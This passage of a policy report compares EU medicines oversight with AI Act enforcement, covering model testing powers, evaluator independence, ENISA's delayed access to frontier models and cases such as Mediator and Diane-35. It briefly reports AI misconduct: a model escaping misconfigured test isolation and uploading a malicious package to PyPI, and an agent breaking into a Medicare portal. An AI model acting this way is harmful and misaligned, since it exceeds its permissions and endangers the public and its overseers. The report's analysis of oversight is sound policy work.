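The reform keeps the rapporteur system but, by EMA's count, cuts the agency's scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, CHMP and PRAC. The committees for children's medicines, rare diseases and advanced therapies will disappear, and working parties will provide more of the specialist knowledge. EPTRI worries that the agency will lose dedicated, permanent expertise on children. Fewer committees should free some national staff, but a working party has less influence than a committee that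 adopts its own opinions.

PRAC will have two representatives of patients and two of health professionals, instead of one of each. Under the compromise text of February 2026, published by the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen, each pair will share one vote, so the number of votes on PRAC will stay at 35.

The same text obliges committees to appoint their rapporteurs from members other than the representatives of patients and health professionals. It allows a committee to replace a rapporteur who can't meet the deadlines. It also gives suitable national experts priority over external ones in the working parties, so the national authorities will remain the main source of expertise.

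The standard scientific assessment of a new medicine will take 180 days instead of 210 under new EU rules, according to *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by DG SANTE, the Commission's health department. In the decentralised procedure, the lead country will have 105 days to write its report, and the other countries will have 75 days to agree, down from 90. Companies will get answers sooner, but countries without a leading role will have less time to find mistakes. Four and ten years after the new rules start to apply, the EMA will have to publish figures on how national and external experts share the work. The first figures should appear around the end of 2032.

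### What the AI Board can and cannot do

The AI Board looks a little like PRAC because every member state has a seat, but its job under Article 66 of the AI Act is to advise and assist the Commission and the member states. It helps national authorities coordinate, collects and shares expertise, and issues recommendations and opinions on how to apply the Act. It can also receive member states' views on the scientific panel's qualified alerts. This is its closest equivalent to PRAC members commenting on a rapporteur's draft, but the Board has no draft assessment to comment on.

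| | PRAC | AI Board |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | 27 national members, six experts, and one representative each of patients and health professionals | One representative of each member state |
| Main qualification | Expertise in drug safety | Relevant competences and powers at home |
| Who writes the assessment | A named member's team, mostly national staff | Nobody on the Board's behalf |
| Result | A recommendation on a particular medicine, with any dissent published | Advice on applying the Act |
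| Payment for national assessments | Fees that companies pay through the EMA | None |

The AI Act does not name one national authority to monitor a given model for the others. This matters little for the model itself, because the AI Office already monitors it for the whole EU. The gap is more serious for products such as the Munich firm's hiring tool. Germany, Poland and Spain could each investigate it, and they may agree to do so jointly, but no rule requires one of them to write an assessment for all three. The Act has a procedure for extending one country's restrictions to others, but it starts only after a national authority has investigated and acted. A country that lacks the staff to investigate can't ask the Board to appoint another country to do it.

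National authorities also receive no payment for assessing a problem on behalf of others. The only comparable payment in the Act is one that countries themselves may have to make for using the scientific panel's experts. An authority with five AI specialists would therefore have to take them off domestic cases to help its neighbours, and its finance ministry might reasonably question that. Member states must report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff. The Board can discuss these reports, which may reveal shortages but don't provide funding to fix them.

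Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission already charges very large platforms and search engines an annual supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act has no general supervision fee for model developers. A fee based on net income would raise little from developers that make losses, so a charge based on the cost of the work, as in the medicines system, would be more reliable.

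Finally, the member states never vote together on the scientific evidence about a model. If the AI Office concluded that a frontier model was safe enough to stay on the market, a national expert who disagreed could object at a Board meeting. The Act does not require anyone to publish the expert's reasons, whereas a PRAC member who loses a vote can put a dissent on the public record.

A binding vote on frontier models would be useful only if the Board members casting it understood the evidence. PRAC's members must have expertise in drug safety, and most can draw on national staff who assess medicines every day. Under the AI Act, member states choose Board members mainly for their ability to coordinate policy at home, and many of the authorities that support them are new. Giving the present Board a binding vote would therefore add political control before it added much scientific scrutiny.

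## Who can test a frontier model, and with what access

National teams assessing a medicine check the company's data and reasoning from trials it has already run. They almost never give the drug to patients themselves. The developer of a frontier model also writes up its own tests, but outside testers with access to the model can repeat many of them within days and try others the company never thought of. AI supervisors can therefore check a company's claims more directly than medicines regulators can, provided they have access, secure computers and people who know what to try.

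### What a test requires

Testers usually start from a specific threat, such as an attempt to make a biological weapon. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp and has worked with the EU and British governments, says researchers look at historical data on the threat and then measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. For example, they might give two groups of volunteers the same harmless laboratory task and let only one group use the model. If 5 of 50 volunteers succeed without it and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the model has tripled the success rate. The danger to society also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and what else would stop them, which this experiment can't measure.

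Each risk needs its own specialists. For cyber risk, testers let the model attack practice networks. For biological risk, they need scientists who can judge whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. Testers studying loss of control look for signs that a model deceives its users or evades monitoring. They want to read its reasoning and change its surroundings during the test, for which an ordinary customer account is of little use.

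Safeguards make the results harder to interpret. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals by its model GPT-6 Astra as successes, assuming the model could do what it declined to do. This is cautious, but another company could choose differently. If a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50, its score is 80% by OpenAI's method and 30% if refusals count as failures.

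Testing can also cause harm. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured evaluations. One of them was Mythos 5, which has exceptional hacking skills. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of software that programmers install from. Anyone who tests such a model needs isolated computers and staff who notice when the isolation fails. Anthropic made this mistake with its own models, and a national authority with five AI specialists could make it too.

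### The Commission's right to test

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether a company complies with the Act, if the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert. The Office must consult the AI Board first. It may also start with a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal tests and safeguards. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

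The Act mentions access through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and for access to the computers that host it. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state during a test, and to have the same access as the company's employees. It can set a minimum speed so that a company can't provide a connection too slow to be useful. It can make the company switch off logging where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential, because a company that recorded the test questions could train its next model to pass.

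These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. As written, they give outside testers about as much access as any could want. A developer might argue in court that the rules go further than the AI Act allows, although that Act's wording is broad.

Models that a company shares with only a few partners are a harder case. In April 2026 Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, said that the EU had been sidelined over Mythos because Anthropic had not released it on the market. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports her view but adds that, under EU guidelines, even internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. Anthropic and the Commission could argue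 for a long time about whether Mythos, which was shared with about 50 selected organisations, meets either condition.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to test models. It can choose them from a standing list after an open call, hire them through public procurement, or directly appoint members of the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it considers whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. It also checks their information security. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. These criteria don't exclude a national government's institute, so the Commission could already use one.

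The scientific panel is a weaker route to national expertise. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits it to 60 members, with one to three from each member state if enough suitable people apply. Members serve in a personal capacity and can't delegate their work, so appointing an expert from a French institute does not give the panel use of the institute's laboratory.

If the Polish authority asked the panel to help examine the hiring tool, the AI Office would have two weeks to decide whether the request was necessary and proportionate, taking the panel's workload into account. If the Office agreed, the Commission would appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. Three experts could greatly help a small authority, but they could hardly test a frontier model on their own. If the panel needs information from a developer for one of its tasks, a third of its members must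 support the request for information, and the AI Office can still refuse it.

### Evaluators chosen by the companies

Developers will arrange much of the outside testing themselves. Under the voluntary code of practice, they should have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not appoint anyone suitable. The second exception could become important, because qualified evaluators are scarce and a company that offers unattractive terms may find none. After release, developers should give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

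The AI Office has started to work out who is qualified to evaluate models. On 15 July 2026 it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published a report on the discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should know both the risk area and how to test for it, and should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office describes these as its current views, which may change.

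Evaluators will find it difficult to be financially independent as long as the developer chooses and pays them. An evaluator who finds serious problems may not get the next contract. Drug companies also pay for the assessment of their products, but they pay the EMA, and a committee chooses the assessors. The AI Office could similarly pick evaluators from a scored list and pass the developer's fee on to them.

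### Five months of waiting for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tested it and published its findings the same month. The model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The institute could not be certain whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

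European authorities knew much less. The Decoder reports that Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Those talks gave the BSI some understanding of how the model worked but no chance to test it.

On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament that her office had not gained access through its discussions with Anthropic either. Her staff had analysed the model anyway and concluded that its capabilities were significant. Anthropic had declined to attend the session, citing short notice. That month, 30 members of the parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to be given access.

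OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its own new model with hacking capabilities. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, had also begun contacting member states. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look more cooperative than its rival, but the offer was still useful.

In early June Anthropic agreed to give ENISA access to the newer Mythos 5. Within days, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its public sister model, Fable 5, for everyone except US nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports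 that ENISA was cut off while some companies, including Dragos and Cisco, kept the older preview version. On 30 June approved American agencies and members of Anthropic's partner programme regained access to Mythos 5.

ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, three months after the model's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By 10 September the agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had come out a week earlier. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said exactly which configuration ENISA received, so outsiders will find it hard to interpret any results.

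| Tester | Model | Access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | Tested by April |
| Germany's BSI | Mythos Preview | Only talks as of April |
| AI Office | Mythos Preview | Talks without access as of 6 May |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | Agreed in early June, testing by 10 September |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | About a week after release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5.1 | None before release |

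Legal power explains less of this access than one might expect. The British institute had no legal right to demand Mythos. The Commission said in May that it would use its new powers to obtain access if necessary, and ENISA had the model less than six weeks after those powers took effect. The prospect of a formal demand may have helped, but the Commission has not said so, and The Next Web describes the arrangement as voluntary. Article 92 gives access to the Commission and the experts it appoints, but gives ENISA no right of its own.

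Technical skill probably did more to help the British institute get access to models. It has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and by April it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. Developers that give it access get expert testing in return. But the institute has no legal right to that access, and Martino Lena notes that Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without letting it test the model first.

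The US order added an obstacle that European law and expertise could not remove. If the US government issued a similar order during an Article 92 evaluation, the developer might have to break either US or EU law.

How much the delay mattered is uncertain. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the parliament that companies were already using less capable models to find and fix flaws in their software, and that he did not expect a "doomsday". He may well be right about Mythos, which Anthropic kept from the general public. A five-month wait would be much worse if criminals could use the model from the first day.

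CEPS concludes that the AI Office should be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities in house. The August powers have since addressed the part of its complaint about the EU having to ask a private company for permission, but they do not give the office more staff.

### The people available

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published the same week, put the evaluation unit at 36. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told the parliament the figure was more than 40, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).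 These small differences may reflect different dates.

Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen. But the code of practice requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The unit has 38 people, including managers, to cover every frontier developer, or fewer than ten for each risk. The British institute has more than twice as many technical staff.

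The Commission wants to hire 38 more people for the AI Office if the 2027 EU budget allows. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that about 40 additional posts should become available across the safety and compliance units during 2027, which would increase their combined staff by more than half.

Filling the posts may be harder than funding them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found recent job advertisements offering lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while top AI companies can offer packages worth millions. The Decoder adds that hiring takes months and candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. Britain can pay its testers more than standard rates, but Canal has seen several British officials leave for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less.

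The AI Office went a long time without a lead scientific adviser, whose job includes supporting model testing. Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford, now holds the post. The office also uses outside specialists. *‘You should freak out’* (The Irish Times, March 2026) reported that EU regulators were getting expert help to watch for signs that companies were losing control of their AI.

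Some member states have useful institutions of their own. In early 2025, France launched INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and safety that connects existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. Spain has a dedicated AI supervisor, AESIA, and Germany's BSI has cybersecurity expertise. The British institute still appears to be far ahead of all three in testing unreleased frontier models.

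Many other countries are much further from being able to test a frontier model. When enforcement began in August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reminded member states that success would depend on properly designating their authorities and giving them enough resources. It does not report how many had done so. A count of designations would reveal little about testing capacity, because a government can designate an authority with a single decree but may need years to build a team that can evaluate a model.

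### Two lead institutes for each risk

Because there are so few testers, the EU could borrow the rapporteur system from medicines regulation. The AI Office would obtain access to the models and set the testing methods. Two national institutes would run the tests, and the other countries could comment on the results and rely on them.

Medicines regulators divide this work by product, since a team can build up knowledge of a substance that may stay on the market for decades. Knowledge of a particular AI model goes out of date much faster. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, released Mythos 5 to its partners in June and had version 5.1 by September. A good test of hacking skills can still be useful after all three have been replaced.

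It would therefore be better to assign institutes to risks than to developers. With five developers and four risks, giving each developer its own pair of institutes would mean that all five pairs needed specialists in all four risks. Giving each risk its own pair would take only four pairs with one specialism each, and each pair could compare all five developers' models using the same test. Some dangers would involve more than one risk. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal, for instance, was both out of control and breaking into a computer system. The AI Office would have to combine the institutes' results and look for such overlaps itself.

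National laboratories in the EU also share the work of testing medicines. They test batches of vaccines before sale, and once one laboratory has approved a batch, the other EU countries accept the result. The laboratories use common guidelines and regularly test identical samples to see whether their results agree. The AI Office could similarly give every interested institute the same model with a few hidden abilities and appoint the institutes that find them. Because skill varies between institutes, this would be fairer than relying on reputation, and it would give newcomers a chance.

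Some duplication is worthwhile. Axios reports that the EU's approach emphasises several independent checks over relying on a company's own assessment. The second institute should therefore repeat the most important tests without seeing the first one's results. A third repetition might still help in a disputed case, but repeating the tests in all 27 member states would mostly take up the developer's staff time.

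More testers also mean more places where secrets can leak. If each institute had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 3% with three institutes and about 24% with 27. Nobody knows the real figure, and it surely varies between institutes. The weights can stay on the developer's computers, since the Commission's rules allow testers to work there. But testers also learn how to get around a model's safeguards, and that knowledge could be dangerous if it leaked.

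National security makes cooperation harder. Suppose the French cybersecurity agency finds in a test that a model can break into software that governments across Europe use. France might want to protect its own systems before telling anyone else, and the other countries would have to trust it to share the finding promptly. The lead institutes would need a firm rule on when to inform the AI Office, the software's maker and the other member states.

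Secrecy can also be a reason to test at national level. Experts on biological weapons may need classified information that their government would not send to Brussels. A national institute could use that information and report only its conclusions. Only another institute with the right security clearances could fully check them.

The procedure would have to be much faster than the one for medicines. A periodic drug safety report normally takes 105 days to reach a committee vote, and Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in about that time. A standing list of experts would help, because the Commission can appoint from it without running a new selection. The AI Office would also need enough testers of its own for emergencies, when even a few weeks may be too long.

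The Commission could try this without a new law by appointing national institutes as its independent experts, but two of its criteria could cause problems. The Commission considers recent contracts with a developer when it judges independence, and an institute may need such an agreement to test a model early. The voluntary cooperation that gave the British institute its experience could therefore count against a European one. The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before, which could count against an institute that is supposed to lead on the same risk for years. Neither criterion automatically disqualifies anyone, so the Commission could solve both problems by explaining how it will apply them.

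### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. The AI Office is considering a related idea, embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. These evaluators would not have to be EU officials. On 27 November 2026, the office invited experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027.

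Such a team could examine models before release, or models a company never intends to release. With access to OpenAI's records, evaluators might have found the Medicare breach sooner than the company did. Evaluators with such access could also see how a company decides it has tested enough. Martino Lena argues that access alone will not make companies accountable for these judgements, and proposes a public list of decisions that every developer must explain.

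Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office suggests discussing cooling-off periods and the rotation of evaluators. It also asks what evaluators may publish, and how long a company could delay or redact their findings. These details will determine how useful the arrangement is to national authorities, which would otherwise depend on whatever the developer or the AI Office chose to share.

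The Commission can already demand the same access that a company's employees have, but only for a particular evaluation with a stated purpose. A permanent presence at the company would probably need the developer's consent or a change in the law. Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators in September, days after withholding Mythos 5.1 from the British institute.

A company might be unable to give European evaluators the access it promised, even if it wants to. According to Anthropic, the American order in June also covered foreigners inside the United States, so a Hungarian evaluator working in San Francisco would have lost access too.

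## When national authorities act late, alone or unevenly

Once testers or assessors have found a danger, somebody must decide whether to restrict the product. Each national authority can restrict a medicine on its own territory, and countries have sometimes acted years apart. Mediator, Diane-35, AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine and valproate are four well-documented cases, and something different went wrong in each.

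### Eleven years of warnings about Mediator

The French company Servier began selling Mediator in France in September 1976, as an addition to a diet for people with high blood fats or diabetes. Its active substance, benfluorex, is closely related to fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant from the same company. The body turns both into norfenfluramine. Bensadon, Marie and Morelle (2011), who investigated Mediator for the French government's social affairs inspectorate, found in *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR* that either drug, at the recommended doses, produces about the same level of norfenfluramine in the blood. Patients on Mediator were therefore taking an appetite suppressant, even though it was not sold as one.

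In 1995 an international study linked appetite suppressants to pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and fatal disease. The French medicines agency restricted one of them, fenfluramine, that year and suspended it in 1997. It did not restrict Mediator, which contained benfluorex, because its evaluation department did not consider benfluorex an appetite suppressant. The health ministry did, and banned pharmacists from using benfluorex in medicines they mixed themselves, though they could still sell Mediator.

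In September 1998, Italy's medicines agency gave the European working group on drug safety well-documented reports on the toxicity of norfenfluramine. The group discussed benfluorex at many meetings, but the case stalled. In February 2001, Servier sent the French agency a plan for a 12-month trial that included heart scans. The inspectors found no sign that the company ever ran the trial.

By then France had its own evidence. In February 1999 the drug safety centre in Marseille received a report of heart valve disease in a patient taking Mediator, and a report of pulmonary hypertension followed in June. The inspectors concluded that France should have withdrawn the drug that year. Instead, the agency's drug safety unit downgraded the valve case to "doubtful" without asking Marseille for the detailed documents the doctor had sent.

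In October 2003 the Spanish agency told the EMA about another case of valve disease. Servier asked to withdraw the drug, Mediator, in Spain and Italy, but the French expert committees never learned of the Spanish case in those terms. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L’étrange confusion de l’ancien directeur de l’AFSSAPS* reports that France's public audit court complained in 2006 that Mediator was still on sale in France after its withdrawal in Spain. The head of the French agency replied, wrongly, that sales had stopped.

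The decisive evidence came largely from outside the agency. *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* (Frachon, Etienne and colleagues, 2010) compared patients at a hospital in Brest who had unexplained leaking heart valves with patients whose valve disease had a known cause. Of the 27 unexplained cases, 19 had taken benfluorex, compared with 3 of the 54 others. France's health insurance fund also found a strong link in its own data. The French suspension took effect on 30 November 2009, and in December the EMA recommended withdrawing benfluorex throughout the EU. Available studies attribute 500 to 2,000 deaths to the drug, according to *Rapport sur la pharmacovigilance et gouvernance de la chaîne du médicament* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011).

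Most of the blame lies in France, where courts later convicted Servier. The inspectors also warn against generalising from one drug. But oversight at the European level failed too. Italy's warning started a discussion that had no deadline and did not have to end in a decision. When Servier voluntarily withdrew the drug from two markets, no procedure required anyone to ask why it should stay on sale in a third.

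### How one country's alarm becomes an EU decision

EU law now has a procedure for urgent safety concerns about medicines, called the urgent Union procedure. If a member state is considering suspending a medicine on safety grounds and thinks the matter is urgent, it must inform the other member states, the EMA and the Commission. This notification starts a review by PRAC, the EMA's safety committee, which has 60 days to make a recommendation. For nationally authorised medicines, the member states' coordination group then has another 30 days to take a position. Less urgent concerns go through an ordinary referral, which takes longer.

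If patients need protection at once, the country can suspend the medicine on its own territory before the review ends, provided it gives its reasons by the next working day. The suspension lasts only until the EU reaches a final decision. The Commission can also ask all the other countries to take temporary measures during the review.

A 2012 amendment, adopted after the Mediator affair, requires a company that stops selling a medicine to say whether it is doing so for safety reasons, even if it stops in only one country. If Servier stopped selling the drug in Spain today because of valve disease, it would have to tell the authorities, and any member state or the Commission could start a review covering France.

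### France acts alone on Diane-35

Diane-35, a hormonal acne treatment from the German company Bayer, soon tested the new procedure. By 2013, national authorities in every member state except Cyprus had authorised the drug. It also prevents pregnancy, and many French women took it only as a contraceptive, a use the French authorisation did not cover.

On 30 January 2013 the French medicines agency, ANSM, announced that it would suspend Diane-35 and its generics (ANSM, 2013). It cited data showing that women on the pill were four times as likely to develop blood clots in their veins as women who took no such treatment. It considered the drug only moderately effective against acne and noted that alternatives existed. France had linked four deaths over 25 years to use of the drug, according to *Bayer says reintroducing Diane-35 in France* (Burger, 2014).

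PRAC opened its review within about a week. In May it concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for women with excessive hair growth, or with moderate to severe acne that other treatments had not cleared. France still suspended the drug on 21 May. According to EMA's *Benefits of Diane 35 and its generics outweigh risks* (2013), the coordination group then backed PRAC by 26 votes to 1. Because the vote was not unanimous, the case went to the Commission, whose decision of 25 July bound every member state.

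That was 176 days after the French announcement. France then took almost as long to comply, and Diane-35 returned to French pharmacies on 15 January 2014. Dominique Maraninchi, the agency's director, told Le Quotidien du Pharmacien in its article *Diane 35* that "our opinion has not changed".

The two sides agreed on more than the vote suggests. PRAC put the risk of clots at 1.5 to 2 times that of pills containing levonorgestrel, an older hormone. This is compatible with the French figure, because levonorgestrel pills also raise the risk compared with taking no pill. The two sides disagreed mainly about which patients to consider. PRAC judged the drug as doctors were supposed to prescribe it, with new precautions. The French agency had found that about 80% of use fell outside the authorisation, and it doubted that the benefits justified the risk even for acne.

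A national authority is well placed to know how its own doctors use a drug. But taking the drug away from all patients was too broad a response, because some women with severe acne had already tried the alternatives.

France lost the vote but got much of what it wanted, because the EU decision restricted the use of Diane-35 against acne and doctors everywhere received a checklist of risk factors. French sales fell from 4 million blister packs a year to less than 1 million in 2013 and later settled at about 1.3 million, according to ANSM's *Diane 35 et ses génériques*. The agency attributes the fall to its suspension of the drug. But Maraninchi said that consumption had dropped by 80% just before the drug left the market, so the publicity, rather than the suspension, may have caused most of the fall.

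### AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021

At least 13 countries temporarily stopped using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, many of them at almost the same time. Denmark paused it on 11 March 2021 after reports of unusual blood clots, and Italy stopped using one batch the same day. Germany, France and Italy halted the vaccine entirely on 15 March. Fortune (2021) reported that they did so against the advice of the EMA and the World Health Organization, when each had vaccinated just 11% of its adults.

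PRAC held an extraordinary meeting on 18 March, when about 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. The EMA had reviewed 7 cases of clots in multiple blood vessels and 18 cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain, according to its statement *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) on the Cyprus Press and Information Office's website. The committee considered a link to the vaccine possible but not proven, and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Most countries resumed vaccination, some only for certain age groups.

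By 4 April the EU database EudraVigilance contained 169 reports of clots in the brain's veins, and about 34 million people had received the vaccine. The reporting rate had risen from 0.9 to 5 per million in less than three weeks, partly because doctors now knew what to look for and partly because a clot can take a week or two to appear. That month PRAC concluded that clots combined with low blood platelets were a very rare side effect of the vaccine. The EMA still considered the vaccine's overall benefits greater than its risks.

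The governments had been right to suspect the vaccine, and the EMA had been right that its benefits outweighed its risks overall. But that balance depended on the patient. A 70-year-old in a city full of infections had much to gain from the vaccine, while a 25-year-old in a region with few cases and other vaccines on the way had little. The EMA's first assessment covered the EU population as a whole, but health ministries had to decide whom to vaccinate the next day.

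Countries then adopted different policies. ECDC's *Overview of EU/EEA country recommendations on COVID-19 vaccination with Vaxzevria*, a survey by the EU's disease control agency, found that 15 countries were giving the vaccine only to certain age groups by 12 May. Another 12 followed the EMA's product information, and two had stopped using the vaccine. Some of this variation made sense, since infection rates and supplies of other vaccines differed. But local conditions are unlikely to fully explain why France set its minimum age at 55, Germany at 60 and Finland at 65.

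No referral could have settled these differences, because governments run their own vaccination campaigns. The EU can decide that a vaccine may stay on the market but can't make Denmark offer it.

The suspensions probably damaged trust somewhat. DW's *European trust in AstraZeneca COVID vaccine plunges* (2021) describes a poll of around 8,000 people in seven countries, taken between 12 and 18 March. In Germany, France, Spain and Italy, more people now considered the vaccine unsafe than safe. The polling company blamed the suspensions, but news of the clots would have worried people anyway, and a poll can't separate the two effects.

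The effect on willingness to get vaccinated is less clear. In Denmark, which had acted first, willingness held up, according to *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine*. The University of Stirling's *AstraZeneca suspension did not impact vaccine intentions* reports the same for Britain, which had not suspended the vaccine. In and around Luxembourg, people became more willing to get vaccinated immediately after the EMA's statement of 18 March, when countries were also resuming vaccination together. A pause that ends quickly with a shared explanation may therefore do little lasting harm.

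### Valproate and the warnings that did not arrive

Valproate treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder. If a woman takes it during pregnancy, her child has about a 10% risk of malformations and a 30% to 40% risk of developmental problems. Britain asked for an EU review in 2013. In November 2014 the member states endorsed PRAC's advice that girls, and women who could become pregnant, should take valproate only if other treatments did not work or they could not tolerate them. Doctors and patients were to receive material explaining the risks.

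This time the countries agreed on the rule but did not make sure it reached patients. In a 2017 survey of women with epilepsy by three British epilepsy charities, 18% of those taking valproate did not know about the risks in pregnancy, and more than two thirds had not received the official warning material. Similar concerns led the French agency to ask for a second EU review in March 2017, more than two years after the first decision. The EMA held its first public hearing that September, and affected families gave evidence.

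The 2018 rules were much stricter than those of 2014, which had largely relied on doctors to read the information and pass it on. The new rules banned valproate during pregnancy for bipolar disorder, and for epilepsy unless no suitable alternative existed. Women who could become pregnant could take it only under a pregnancy prevention programme, which required effective contraception, a specialist's review at least once a year and a signed form confirming that they understood the risks. The programme also required doctors to check regularly that each patient had the information. The box had to carry a visible warning.

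AI regulators can avoid part of this problem because when a developer corrects a chatbot on its own servers, every user gets the new version at once. But a warning to employers not to rely on a hiring tool's scores can fail as the first valproate warnings did, so national authorities would have to find out whether employers had changed anything.

### How unevenly countries withdraw medicines

These four cases are famous, so they may not be typical. In 2016 Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson published a broader review of 462 medicines withdrawn in at least one country because of side effects between 1953 and 2013. Only 43 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 (39%) were withdrawn in just one country. For 72% of the medicines, the supporting evidence consisted of individual case reports.

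The figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a country can't withdraw a medicine that was never sold there. The review also covers the whole world and includes decades before the EU's current rules. These limits do less to explain the delays it found. The median time from the first report of a side effect to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years, and it did not consistently get shorter.

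### Disorder or a second chance

National action before an EU decision can catch a danger that the central office has missed, but it can also look disorderly. If one country bans a product while its neighbours keep selling it, citizens may conclude that nobody knows what is safe. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why both views have some merit.

Suppose the central authority has overlooked a real danger, and each of the 27 national authorities has a 10% chance of noticing it and acting. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%. If the product is instead safe, and each authority has a 2% chance of wrongly restricting it, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁷, or about 42%. Having many independent authorities makes it more likely that one will catch a danger the others missed, but it also makes false alarms common.

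National authorities are not fully independent of one another. Germany, France and Italy halted the AstraZeneca vaccine on the same day, so their decisions should not count as three separate judgements. Small countries may follow large ones. This dependence makes isolated false alarms rarer, but it also makes an authority less likely to catch a problem that the others have missed.

The harm from the two kinds of error also differs from case to case. If France was wrong about Diane-35, some women went without an acne treatment for eight months. Pausing a vaccine during a pandemic could lead to deaths within weeks. With Mediator, acting on Italy's warning would have done patients very little harm, since the drug had hardly any proven benefit, while waiting probably led to hundreds of deaths.

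On this evidence, the EU should let countries act early as long as their action triggers a quick common review. Italy's warning about Mediator did not trigger a review, whereas France's suspension of Diane-35 led to one, and the conflict ended with a binding decision, though France was slow to follow it. However, the known cases may make early alarms look more reliable than they are, because histories rarely mention an authority that worried about a harmless medicine and quietly dropped the matter.

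### What a national AI authority can do

Under the AI Act, a national authority's options depend on who supervises the product.

| What worries the authority | What it can do | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system it supervises, such as the Munich firm's hiring tool | Order corrections, then restrict or ban it at home (Article 79) | At most 15 working days for corrections, then three months for objections | The authority, or the Commission if there is a dispute |
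| A system under the AI Office, such as a model developer's own chatbot | Ask the office to act (Article 75(2a)) | Four months for a reply | AI Office |
| Missing information about the model inside a high-risk system | Ask the office to obtain it (Article 75(3)) | 30 days | AI Office |
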